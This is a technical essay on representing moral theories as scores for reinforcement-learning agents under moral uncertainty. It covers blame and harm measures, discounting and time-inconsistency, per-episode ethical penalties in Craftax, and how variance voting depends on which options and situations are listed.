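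Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner blame an agent for an outcome to the extent that another act would have made it less likely. For example, six people might be certain to die if the agent does nothing, while pulling a lever would reduce one person's chance of dying to 20% and leave the other five certain to die. An agent who does nothing then has a degree of blame of 0.8 for that one person's death and none for the other five. In the classic trolley problem, an agent who does nothing is fully to blame for all five deaths, so $\alpha=1$ and the conflict between the theories disappears.

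Their formula reduces blame when the better act is costly, so that it does not condemn a man for refusing to give up his own life to save another. If doing nothing is free and switching costs the agent $c$, then

$$\alpha=\frac{N-c}{N}$$

where $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs, which the modeller chooses. A larger $N$ makes cost matter less. For $\alpha$ to fall below 0.2, switching would have to cost the agent more than 80% of $N$.

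Beckers and colleagues instead use their default level of welfare to separate harming from failing to benefit. If Batman keeps golf clubs that he might have given to Robin, he does no harm, because Robin had no reason to expect them. But if Robin is Batman's caddy and has received clubs every season, the default is higher, and Batman harms him by keeping them.

In the trolley case, let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let $d$ be the default for each of the five people on the main track. Their formula for the amount of harm then gives $d$ per person, so $d$ is the same quantity as the fraction $\alpha$. It is 1 if the five are entitled to expect survival, and 0, as in the published scores, if the default already includes the approaching trolley.

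A case in *Quantifying Harm* shows how much the harms charged to an agent depend on how the default is described. A hospital could kill a healthy passer-by and use his organs to save five patients. Beckers and colleagues set everyone's default at their current state of health and conclude that taking the organs harms the passer-by, while leaving him alone harms no one. The second conclusion holds only if the patients' "current state of health" includes their fatal decline. Otherwise, patients who die also fall below their default and count as harmed.

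Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action. They write the harm into the score function itself:

$$V=U-\lambda h$$

Here $U$ is ordinary utility, $h$ is the harm and $\lambda$ is the agent's aversion to causing it. An agent that maximizes expected choice-worthiness makes the same choices if utilitarianism scores options by $U$ and deontology scores them by $-h$. Credences of 55% in utilitarianism and 45% in deontology then correspond to a $\lambda$ of $0.45/0.55$, or about 0.82.

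Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% alive, but doctors favour Treatment 1. Beckers and colleagues analyse the same example and assume that a patient's response to one treatment is independent of their response to the other. They do not report the 46% figure below, but it follows from their method and assumptions.

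| Option | Survive | Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |

Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default action, so Treatment 2 harms the 10% of patients who would have recovered without it but whom it kills. Beckers and colleagues compare each option with all the others and take a cure as the default, so withholding treatment harms everyone who dies but whom either treatment would have cured.

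When all three options are available, the choice of account makes no difference to an agent that mixes a theory about survival with a theory about harm, because Treatment 1 is best or equal best in every column. If only Treatment 2 and no treatment are available, the accounts conflict. On Richens and colleagues' account, Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients and withholding it harms none. On the other account, Treatment 2 harms 20% and withholding it harms 40%, so both theories favour treatment. Under variance voting, an agent with more than half of its credence in the harm theory would withhold Treatment 2 on the first account and give it on the second.

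Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. The objection is fair, but Richens and colleagues do not require that default. For negligence, they suggest comparing a doctor's decision with standard clinical practice. If the standard is Treatment 1, withholding treatment harms 30% of patients instead of none.

### Harm that involves other people's choices

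Several people often contribute to a harm. For example, two assassins might shoot a victim at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have been fatal. Three measures give three different charges to an assassin who knew that the other would shoot.

- On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure the charge is 0, because holding fire would not have made the death less likely.
- Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set the degree of responsibility at $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the agent. Here the other assassin would have to hold fire, so the charge is 1/2.
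- Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, requires an agent to minimize the probability of the outcome first and then, if possible, the probability of causing it. The assassin could have avoided causing the death, so the charge is 1.

A utilitarian who counts deaths is indifferent about whether this assassin shoots, since the victim dies either way. If deontology's charge is 0, neither theory counts against shooting. With a charge of 1/2, both expected choice-worthiness and variance voting forbid shooting, and raising the charge to 1 does not change the verdict.

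Chockler and Halpern's measure also assigns degrees of responsibility within groups. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, each voter has a responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to change sides before that voter could change the result. When the vote is 6 to 5, each of the winner's supporters has a responsibility of 1. If eleven railway controllers voted to let the trolley run, each controller in the majority would lose 5/6 of a point for the five deaths if the vote was unanimous, and 5 points if it was 6 to 5. The measure deliberately ignores the agent's intentions and alternatives, though Chockler and Halpern accept that moral judgments must consider both.

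They define blame as the responsibility an agent should expect before acting. Suppose a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one rifle is loaded, but they don't know which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. As with the two penalties for reckless driving, an encoder can charge the marksmen for either responsibility or blame, because the two have the same average if the marksmen's probabilities are right.

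The fourth question, about harm that passes through someone else's choice, is harder to settle. Richens and colleagues let the modeller leave out causal paths that run through other people's actions. In one of their two examples, Alice steals $1 from Bob just before Eve, a better thief, would have stolen $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. The two cases have identical causal models. If the modeller counts every path, Alice does no harm in either case, because Bob would have fared worse without her. If the modeller leaves out the path through Eve, Alice harms him in both. Most people think she harms Bob only in the robbery, so Richens and colleagues use a different set of paths for each case.

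Beckers and colleagues complain that this gives the modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. Their complaint is especially strong when the harm score is then weighed against another theory's score. Suppose the trolley's switch is locked, and the agent can only hand the key to a stranger who will certainly use it. If the encoder counts the path through the stranger, handing over the key scores −1 under deontology and keeping it scores 0, and the usual conflict follows. If the encoder leaves that path out, both options score 0, so deontology has no influence and the agent hands over the key even with 99% credence in deontology.

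### Whether scope belongs to the theory

A philosopher could object that causal scope is part of what a moral theory claims, so the encoder should not choose it. Someone who thinks allowing a death is as bad as causing one rejects the doing–allowing distinction. An encoder who raises $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 therefore replaces one theory with another, and the new theory needs its own credence.

This is often correct, and it rules out the largest changes made above. But a theory stated in words seldom determines the rest. "Causing harm is worse than allowing it" is true at both 0.19 and 0.21. The doctrine of double effect does not specify whether a second victim doubles the penalty. Beckers and colleagues think that when reasonable people disagree about whether a doctor harms a suffering patient by euthanasia, they may be disagreeing about the default. They give no general method for choosing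 a default.

Even the question of what caused what is not purely factual. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a coffee that nobody has poisoned. Under the standard definition, the antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival, though most people would not call it one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers what is normal or typical, but someone must then decide what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock add that people may disagree about which variables belong in the model, and that their formalism describes such disputes without resolving them.

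Asking a deontologist about particular cases can narrow the range of $\alpha$. If she would never switch the trolley onto one person, however many people it would save, then $\alpha$ is 0. If she would do it to save 1,000 people but not to save 100, then $\alpha$ lies between 0.001 and 0.01.

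## Discounting and adding up over time

A harm that counts against an agent may come long after the act that caused it. The encoder then has to decide how much a later harm counts and how to add up harms that occur at different times. The trolley examples so far required neither decision because all the harm occurred in a single step.

Ecoffet and Lehman allow each theory its own discount factor $\gamma_i$ but set every factor to 1 in their experiments, which all use short episodes. They suggest that other ways of treating time probably have different ethical implications, and that each moral theory might need its own. Their results don't show how discounting affects a verdict, so any figures below without a source are new calculations.

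### A harm twenty steps away

Suppose an act loses 1 point now and prevents five harms, worth 1 point each, twenty steps later. A theory that doesn't discount favours the act by 5 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the benefit is $5\times 0.99^{20}$, or about 4.1, and the theory still favours the act. At 0.9 the benefit is only about 0.6, so the theory opposes it. The verdict reverses at a discount factor of about 0.923, where $5\gamma^{20}=1$.

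Normalization can't undo this reversal, because it doesn't change how each theory ranks the options. Variance voting cancels a discount factor only if the same delay applies to all of a theory's scores, so that the factor shrinks them equally.

Discounting can also change the verdict without changing any theory's ranking. In the double trolley problem, suppose pushing and switching harm people immediately, but the trolley takes twenty steps to reach the five people on the main track. Deontology's scores stay at −4, −1 and 0, and the credences are again 55% in utilitarianism and 45% in deontology.

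| Utilitarianism's discount factor | Its score for doing nothing | Expected choice-worthiness | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | Switch | Switch |
| 0.99 | −4.09 | Switch | Switch |
| 0.96 | −2.21 | Do nothing | Push |
| 0.9 | −0.61 | Do nothing | Do nothing |

At 0.96, utilitarianism still ranks pushing first, switching second and doing nothing last, but doing nothing is now only slightly worse than switching. The agent therefore pushes the man under variance voting, as it did when a cap on welfare scores narrowed the same gap. At 0.9, both theories rank doing nothing first, so every rule with the Pareto property must select it.

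The length of a step also affects the discounted total, and it is often a technical choice. In Atari games, a standard test for reinforcement learning, programs usually repeat each chosen action for four frames, although the original setting was five (Castro, 2025, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*). If a designer halved the length of every step and kept the discount factor at 0.99, the five harms would be forty steps away and count as 3.3 instead of 4.1. To express the same moral view, the designer would have to raise the factor to about 0.995.

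Discounting fits some theories badly. If a designer discounts deontology's penalties by a factor of 0.9 per step, breaking a promise twenty steps from now carries only about 12% of the penalty for breaking one today. The agent would then rather break two promises at that later step than one today, which few deontologists would accept. A designer who gives every theory the same discount factor may therefore misrepresent deontology, even if the factor is right for utilitarianism.

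### Moral views and training settings

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists three reasons designers discount future rewards: to express a preference for earlier rewards, to allow for uncertainty about when the process will end, and to make learning more stable by reducing the error and variance that distant rewards introduce. An encoder should treat these reasons differently.

A preference for earlier benefits can be a moral view. Some philosophers think well-being counts for less simply because it lies in the future, while others think the only defensible discount rate is zero. This disagreement should be represented within the moral theories, by giving different discount factors to theories that differ on it.

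Uncertainty about when an episode will end is a factual matter. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) explains that one can read the discount factor as the probability that an episode continues for another step. If a runaway trolley is twenty steps from five people and has a 1% chance of stopping by itself at each step, the expected number of people harmed is about 4.1, and every theory that counts those harms should use that figure. When the discount factor represents this kind of uncertainty, the designer should give all the theories the same factor. If the simulator already includes the chance of stopping, discounting for it would count it twice.

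Developers can choose a discount factor for reasons unrelated to morality, such as making training more stable. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the factor should ideally come from the task, but programs that use neural networks generally learn more stably with a lower one, even if the objective includes no discounting. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to shorten a model's reasoning, and recommends the lowest factor that doesn't reduce accuracy on the undiscounted task.

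A discount factor chosen for stability still affects what the agent does. At 0.99, a harm 100 steps away keeps 37% of its weight and a harm 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004%, whether or not anyone believes that distant harms matter so little. Castro points out that researchers commonly train agents with a discount factor and then report undiscounted totals, so they evaluate the agents on a different objective from the one they trained them on. Castro wants papers to state the discount factors used in training and in evaluation. For a morally uncertain agent, the evaluation factor for each theory would be the one that theory endorses.

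Setting every discount factor to 1 is still a choice about how to treat time. An undiscounted agent that receives a reward only for reaching its goal has no reason to get there quickly. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* concludes that no way of treating time is neutral, because discounting, cutting off the future at a fixed horizon and averaging reward over time each reduce the influence of some consequences. For example, a single harm does not change the average reward over an endless run.

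### Theories that disagree about time

A designer may be unsure of the discount factor even within one theory. Suppose the designer splits credence equally between 0.99 and 0.9, and the agent can prevent either 20 harms at one step or 21 harms a step later. If the first opportunity is available now, the agent takes it, because a one-step delay reduces the expected value of preventing the 21 harms to about 19.8. If both opportunities are twenty steps further off, the agent prefers to wait for the 21, whose expected discounted value is 9.65, compared with 9.40 for the 20. So the agent plans to wait, but takes the first opportunity when it arrives.

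Averaging causes this reversal by making the agent more impatient about the near future than about the distant future. Neither discount factor would cause it alone. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) describes this present bias both in groups and in a single decision-maker who is unsure which discount function to apply.

Any scheme that doesn't discount by a constant factor per step can produce such reversals. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), an agent initially values going home at 0 and buying a gym membership, exercising and enjoying the benefits at a total of 1, so it buys the membership. After that, it values exercising at −1 and going home at 0, so it goes home without exercising.

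Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows that combining two objectives can have even worse results. Each day an agent either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5 on an objective with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 on an objective with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

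| Plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow on. The next day it faces the same four values, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. The theorem concerns four conditions on a method for combining preferences:

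- The combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- They are dynamically consistent, so the agent ranks tomorrow's options today as it will rank them tomorrow.
- If every objective is indifferent between two prospects, the combined preferences are indifferent too.
- The method works for any set of individual preferences, and each objective can affect the result.

Suppose that the individual preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are dynamically consistent, and that at least three policies are available, none of them a mixture of the other two. Then no method meets all four conditions. The proof calculates the value of a future plan in two ways. One discounts each objective's value by its own factor and then adds the results with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. The other adds the values first and discounts the sum by a common factor $\gamma_\Sigma$. The answers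 must match for every plan, which requires

$$w_1\gamma_1=w_1\gamma_\Sigma\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_2\gamma_2=w_2\gamma_\Sigma$$

Neither weight is zero, so both objectives must have the same discount factor. That contradicts the condition that the method should work for any preferences.

Under moral uncertainty, the credence-weighted sum of the theories' step scores can serve as an ordinary reward only if the theories all use the same discount factor. Otherwise, no single discount factor is right for the combined reward.

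An agent can foresee this problem and still fail to avoid it. Ecoffet and Lehman's $Q_i$ depends on how the agent will actually behave later, so an agent that added up these values would know that it was going to play tomorrow. But today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's, so with equal credences and no normalization, the agent compares 0.5 for playing with 0.3 for working, and plays every day.

Pitis solves this by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount factor at every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 2.70 and playing once more is worth 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. The combined reward is now "non-Markovian", meaning that it depends on the agent's history as well as its current state and action. A program can track this history by storing only one extra number per objective.

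The more patient theory then gains influence over time. Suppose a theory with a discount factor of 0.9 starts with 55% of the weight and one with a factor of 0.99 starts with 45%. The patient theory has the larger share after three steps, about 85% after twenty and 99% after fifty, even though the agent has learned nothing new about morality.

Millner and Heal (2018) prove in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* that a weighted sum keeps plans consistent only if the weights shift in this way. Only constant weights give the same ranking of possible futures at every date. A method can have both properties only if the discount factors are equal. In *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), Jackson and Yariv had concluded that when people's time preferences differ, every efficient method that doesn't let one person decide everything must be inconsistent over time.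 Millner and Heal reply that this conclusion assumes constant weights.

Millner and Heal use two examples to show when each kind of weight is plausible. In the first, Ada and Bertha are twins who receive equal shares of an inheritance. Ten years later, Ada, who is impatient, has spent much more of her share than Bertha has. A planner with constant weights would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would find unfair. In the second, a country discovers oil and each generation has to decide how much to extract. Each generation weighs its own members' opinions afresh, so Millner and Heal think constant weights describe what would probably happen, though they don't claim that it would be right.

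Moral credences differ from both cases because they reflect how well supported a theory is. That support doesn't weaken just because time passes, which favours constant weights. But Millner and Heal also show that shifting weights are equivalent to constant weights on preferences that discount from a single fixed date. So the encoder has to decide whether "later harms matter less" means later than now or later than some starting date. With a fixed date, the credences can stay at 55% and 45% and the agent's plans remain consistent. However, two robots with the same theories and credences might then act differently in the same emergency because one started up earlier.

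Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which mixes the shifted weights with fresh ones at every step, in a proportion the designer must also choose. In an example where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, putting 90% on the shifted weights yields a plan worth 3.105 by the first day's standards. Using only fresh weights yields 2.635. Using only shifted weights yields the maximum of 3.200, but the agent never acts on its new preference.

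### A constant added to every step

When scores add up over time, the encoder also has to decide what score to give an uneventful step. Adding the same constant to every step's score can change which policies are best, even though an interval scale has no fixed zero, because longer courses of action collect the constant more often. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that the best policies are sure to stay the same only if all the courses of action open from a given state last equally long.

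Suppose a robot carrying medicine through a hospital can take a direct corridor, which takes 5 steps but knocks one person over, or a detour, which takes 12 steps and harms nobody. A theory that counts only harm scores the corridor −1 and the detour 0. Adding a constant $c$ to every step changes the scores to $-1+5c$ and $12c$, so the corridor scores higher whenever $c$ is below about −0.14. Designers often deduct a little for each step to encourage speed. A deduction of 0.2 gives −2 for the corridor and −2.4 for the detour, so knocking someone over now scores higher than harming nobody. With only two options, the theory's whole vote under variance voting moves from the detour to the corridor.

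*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports this effect in trained agents. The agents learned from demonstrations, using reward functions that were always positive, always negative or neutral. With positive rewards, they prolonged every episode to the time limit and failed the task in every environment. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end an episode. Where episodes could end in other ways, agents with negative rewards ended them sooner but succeeded less often than agents with neutral rewards.

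*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests treating a finished episode as if it continued forever with a score of 0 at every step. This sets the zero point, because each real step is then compared with a step after the end. Whether an ordinary step should score above 0 can be a moral question. If the episode is the rest of a patient's life, a positive score per step makes living longer good in itself. If an ordinary step scores 0, only harms affect the total, and death prevents any further harms.

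### Harm in one episode, good conduct in another

Suppose one agent commits one violation in every episode, while another commits ten violations in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Both average one violation per episode, so a theory that counts violations scores them equally. A theory that penalizes only episodes with more than one violation favors the first agent. A theory that applies a single penalty to each episode containing a violation, as MoralityGym's moral cost does for event norms, favors the second, because it is penalized in only one episode out of ten.

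The difference lies in where the encoder stops adding and applies a rule that isn't a plain sum. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish three places: at each step, over each whole episode, or on the average of many episodes. If the rule is just a weighted sum, all three give the same best policy, but otherwise they can differ. Their example is a monthly rota that assigns three employees to three tasks involving a toxic substance:

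- When the rule applied to each day's dose, the program kept employees on the tasks that suited their skill.
- When it applied to each month's total, the program rotated them to keep everyone near the monthly limit, which sometimes meant exceeding the daily one.
- When it applied to the long-run average, the program protected the two more skilled employees and sacrificed the third.

Mertens and colleagues present this as an illustration. They used a different learning algorithm for each version, so the algorithms may explain part of the difference.

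Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, ran a more controlled comparison in Craftax, a survival game in which agents gather resources and fight monsters. They defined three kinds of violation: killing a harmless creature, harvesting more than 8 units of wood in an episode, and killing a hostile creature from more than five tiles away. Each violation brought a penalty of 10, and Singh and colleagues compared four ways of training:

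- **Direct penalties** added the penalty to the game reward. Some versions also ended the episode after one or several violations.
- **A weighted sum** multiplied the penalty by a fixed weight, which they varied from 0.1 to 10.
- **A Lagrangian constraint** adjusted the penalty during training to keep the average number of violations per episode below a limit.
- **A per-episode budget** gave credit for an episode's game reward only if the violations in that episode stayed within a stated number.

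For the per-episode budget, the agent maximized the average of

$$u=g\big(12\,(k+0.5-v)\big)\,R-c\,v$$

where $R$ is the episode's game reward, $v$ its number of violations, $k$ the budget and $c$ a small charge per violation. The function $g$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. With a budget of one, an episode with one violation keeps 99.8% of its game reward and an episode with two keeps only 0.2%.

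The study consisted of 183 training runs, with three random seeds for each configuration. None of the four methods achieved a higher average game reward than the others for the same average number of violations. Without any ethical penalty, agents scored about 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Avoiding nearly all killing reduced the score to about 31 under every method.

Singh and colleagues then compared agents with similar average rewards on the rule against killing:

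| Method | Average game reward | Episodes with more than one killing | Average killings in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode budget of one | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The weighted-sum agent looks much worse partly because its overall killing rate was nearly twice that of the other two. The Lagrangian agent is a fairer comparison, since its reward and killing rate almost match those of the per-episode agent. The difference between these two is statistically significant but small. It was much larger on the wood rule, where the worst tenth of episodes averaged 1.14 violations for the per-episode agent and 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. The wood evidence is weaker, though, because one run collapsed and the agents had little incentive to use their budget.

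The per-episode agent could also observe its running totals, which might have explained its advantage. Singh and colleagues tested this by giving a weighted-sum agent the same information. Its worst episodes were still about as bad as those of an ordinary weighted-sum agent with a similar reward, so the researchers attribute the per-episode agent's advantage to its objective.

The study also tested discounting as a training setting. The per-episode method rewards each step with the change in $u$, and these changes add up to the episode's final $u$ only when the discount factor is 1. Using 0.99 lowered game reward by about 3 points on the killing rule, with violations still under control, but improved results on the wood rule. The agent gave up about the same amount of reward to stay within a budget of one killing, so this training choice affected game reward about as much as the ethical rule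 did.

Singh and colleagues argue that training and evaluation should look at individual episodes because good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. Many deontologists would agree. A utilitarian who cares only about total harm would be indifferent between one killing in each of ten episodes and ten killings in one, and could use the average across episodes. Anyone encoding both views therefore needs to add up episodes differently for each. The Craftax experiments don't test a mixture of moral theories, because every run trades game reward against a single ethical penalty.

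## Which options, situations and theories are listed

The choices discussed so far mostly change a theory's scores. Under variance voting, a modeller can also change a theory's influence without changing any of its scores. The rule divides each theory's scores by their spread, so the modeller has to choose which options to measure that spread over. If the agent makes many decisions, the modeller also has to choose which situations to include in the average.

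Ecoffet and Lehman define the square of the spread as

$$\sigma_i^2=\mathbf{E}_{s\sim S}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_a\big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of actions available in state $s$, $\mu_i(s)$ is the average value that theory $i$ gives them, and $S$ is the distribution of states that the agent encounters under its own policy. Actions the agent never takes still affect the spread, as do situations where the theories agree about what to do.

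The results below without a cited source are new calculations. They treat each trolley problem as a single decision and, unless stated otherwise, assume equal credences in utilitarianism and deontology.

In the classic trolley problem, suppose the number of people on the main track, $X$, varies evenly from 1 to 10 between episodes, as it did when Ecoffet and Lehman trained their agents. Utilitarianism's spread is then 2.60 and deontology's is 0.5, so the agent switches when

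$$\frac{X-1}{2.60}>\frac{1}{0.5}$$

So the agent switches only if $X$ exceeds about 6.2. The threshold would be about 3.3 if $X$ varied from 1 to 5, and about 58 if $X$ varied from 1 to 100. Whether the agent saves five people therefore depends on how many people are on the track in other episodes.

Situations without a trolley also affect the verdict. Suppose half of the agent's decisions are about whether to tell a harmless lie, to which deontology assigns a penalty of 3 points and utilitarianism assigns none. Deontology's spread rises to 1.12, utilitarianism's falls to 1.84, and the agent now switches for more than about 2.6 people.

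A defender of variance voting could argue that a theory with fixed influence should have most of it in the situations where the most is at stake. This is reasonable if the situations match those the agent will face, but in a simulator the designer picks them, often for convenience.

### The doomsday option

Ecoffet and Lehman's doomsday trolley problem adds a third option to the classic problem, which harms a very large number of people:

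| Theory | Switch the trolley onto one bystander | Do nothing; the trolley hits $X$ people | Trigger doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −$X$ | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories rank the doomsday option last, and the trained agents never chose it. But adding it changed the verdict of variance voting from switching to doing nothing at many combinations of $X$ and credence. Doomsday increases the spread of utilitarianism's scores far more than the spread of deontology's. Variance voting divides each theory's scores by their spread, so the utilitarian gap between switching and doing nothing shrinks.

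The result violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option should not make an agent switch from one of the original two to the other. Kenneth Arrow proved that a deterministic voting rule can satisfy both this condition and the Pareto property only if one predetermined voter decides everything. Variance voting has the Pareto property, so it must violate independence in some cases. Expected choice-worthiness satisfies both, but only by treating the theories' units as comparable, which the rules covered by Arrow's theorem cannot do.

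Nash voting gave the same verdicts whether or not doomsday was listed as an option. Neither theory's program favors doomsday, so neither has to use any of its budget to oppose it.

Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the direction of the effect to the particular scores they used. Changing only deontology's score for doomsday shows how much depends on it:

| Doomsday's score on utilitarianism | Doomsday's score on deontology | The agent switches when $X$ is |
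|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Not listed | above 6.2 |
| −300 | −10 | never, for $X$ up to 10 |
| −300 | −58 | above 6.2 |
| −300 | −300 | above 2.0 |

With the published scores, including doomsday favours doing nothing. If deontology also scored doomsday at −300, including it would favour switching, and at about −58 it would make no difference. Deontology's published score of −10 implies that causing a catastrophe is only ten times as bad as diverting a trolley onto one person. A deontologist who counts each person the agent harms would consider it 300 times as bad.

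In the double trolley problem, adding an option that is never chosen can lead to any of the three original verdicts, depending on that option's deontological score. In one example, there are five people on the main track, the agent has 55% credence in utilitarianism and 45% in deontology, and the spread of scores is measured over this decision alone. The added option, doomsday, has a utilitarian score of −300. The agent does nothing if doomsday's deontological score is −10, switches the trolley if it is −300, and pushes the man if it is −3,000.

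These thresholds do not carry over to the trained agents. In the gridworld, the agent can move up, down, left or right at each step, and two moves that lead to the same outcome count as two options. The agent also passes through several states in each episode, including some where its next move makes little difference. The one-step version therefore shows in which direction a pair of doomsday scores shifts the verdict, but not the scores at which the trained agent's verdict changes.

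In the gridworld, the spread also depends on the agent's own behaviour, because its policy determines which states it visits. Ecoffet and Lehman trained a neural network to estimate the spread for each division of credence, and the estimates settled in their experiments. They also constructed a case in which the estimates cannot settle. Two theories have equal credence, and in the opening choice each prefers a different action by 100 points. Either action leads to a further choice on which the theories agree, but the stakes are higher for one of them. If the agent takes theory 2's preferred action, the average variance is 1,300 for theory 2 and 1,252 for theory 1. The lower variance gives theory 1 slightly more influence, so the agent switches to theory 1's preferred action. That reverses the figures, and the agent switches back. Taking each action half of the time would be stable, but their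 algorithm always picks a single action.

### Two ways of flicking a switch

A modeller must also decide what counts as one option. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an objection from the philosopher Graham Oddie that applies to both the Borda count and variance voting. In the example, Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch or push a large man. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism and 30% in each of two Kantian theories, both of which rank doing nothing first. Under the Borda count, flicking the switch beats doing nothing by 50 points to 40. If the switch can go left or right, with the same effect, doing nothing wins by 60 points to 50, because it gains a point for each option ranked below it.

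Variance voting has the same weakness, though the effect may be small. In another example from MacAskill and colleagues, two theories score four options as follows, and each theory has a variance of 54:

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 10 |
| B | 16 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 22 |

Listing D as two separate options with the same scores changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2 and reduces theory 2's influence. The credence in theory 1 at which A overtakes D falls from 40% to about 39%, so D becomes slightly less likely to win.

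MacAskill and colleagues reply that each option should have a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Splitting an option in two then splits its weight too, so the Borda scores and variances stay the same.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, accepts that this works when someone describes one option in more detail. It fails when the agent gains another option exactly like one it already has, such as a second switch beside the first. The two switches together weigh more than the original, so the spread can still change, even though the new switch lets the agent achieve nothing new.

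### Deleting options that every theory rejects

A simpler remedy for the doomsday problem is to remove any option that every theory ranks below some other option, and to measure the spread over the rest. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this solution is fragile, because if a third theory favours doomsday, even one with very little credence, the option has to go back on the list.

Suppose this third theory has only 0.1% credence and is indifferent between switching and doing nothing. It can still change which of the two the agent chooses. In the one-step problem with the published scores and eight people on the track, the agent would switch if doomsday were off the list. Including the third theory puts doomsday back on the list, and the agent does nothing.

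Deleting an option can also change the verdict by itself. When utilitarianism counted life-years in the double trolley problem, both theories ranked switching below doing nothing. An agent with 55% credence in utilitarianism did nothing. If the modeller deletes switching, only two options remain, and variance voting follows the theory with more credence. That theory is utilitarianism, so the agent pushes the man.

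Ecoffet and Lehman mention another possibility, counting only the actions that the current policy takes, but leave it to future work. One obstacle is that a deterministic policy takes only one action in each state, so there is no spread to measure within that state.

### Measuring the spread more broadly

A method could instead measure each theory's spread over all conceivable options. Listing doomsday would then change nothing, because the measure would already include it. MacAskill and colleagues call such methods broad, and call a method narrow if it uses only the options in the decision at hand. They tentatively prefer narrow methods, partly because people could hardly apply a broad one, since they would need to know roughly where their options rank among everything that anyone could ever do.

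*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, which MacAskill and Ord wrote with Owen Cotton-Barratt, comes down on the other side. It argues that narrow methods cannot treat a decision as more important for one theory than for another, although a lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. It also proves that narrow methods can give circular advice. Consider three theories:

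| Option | Theory R (40% credence) | Theory S (30%) | Theory T (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, every narrow method of this kind picks the one that ranks higher under the theories with more total credence. The agent therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

Gustafsson describes a further problem for narrow methods. An agent with equal credence in two theories is about to read an argument that will favour one of them, but does not know which. If it favours theory 1, the agent will choose between "up", worth 5 on theory 1 and 1 on theory 2, and "down", worth 4 on both. If it favours theory 2, the choice is the same with the theories' scores exchanged. Under narrow variance voting, the agent follows the more credible theory and goes up in either case. If the argument shifts credence by 10 percentage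 points, always going up has an expected value of 3.4 on each theory, which is worse on both than the 4 from always going down.

Averaging the spread over both situations, as Ecoffet and Lehman's formula would, avoids this outcome. The two theories then have equal spreads, and the 3-point loss under the less credible theory outweighs the 1-point gain under the other, so the agent goes down. Gustafsson objects to such solutions because they make the right choice depend on options the agent can no longer reach.

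A broad method also needs a weight for each situation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues average the variance over the sets of options an agent might face, weighted by the agent's "fundamental prior", the probabilities it would assign before learning anything. They do this instead of using all conceivable options at once because, on many moral views, an option's score depends on which alternatives are available. They accept that their method is hard to apply, since they want to define the correct choice, not supply a practical procedure.

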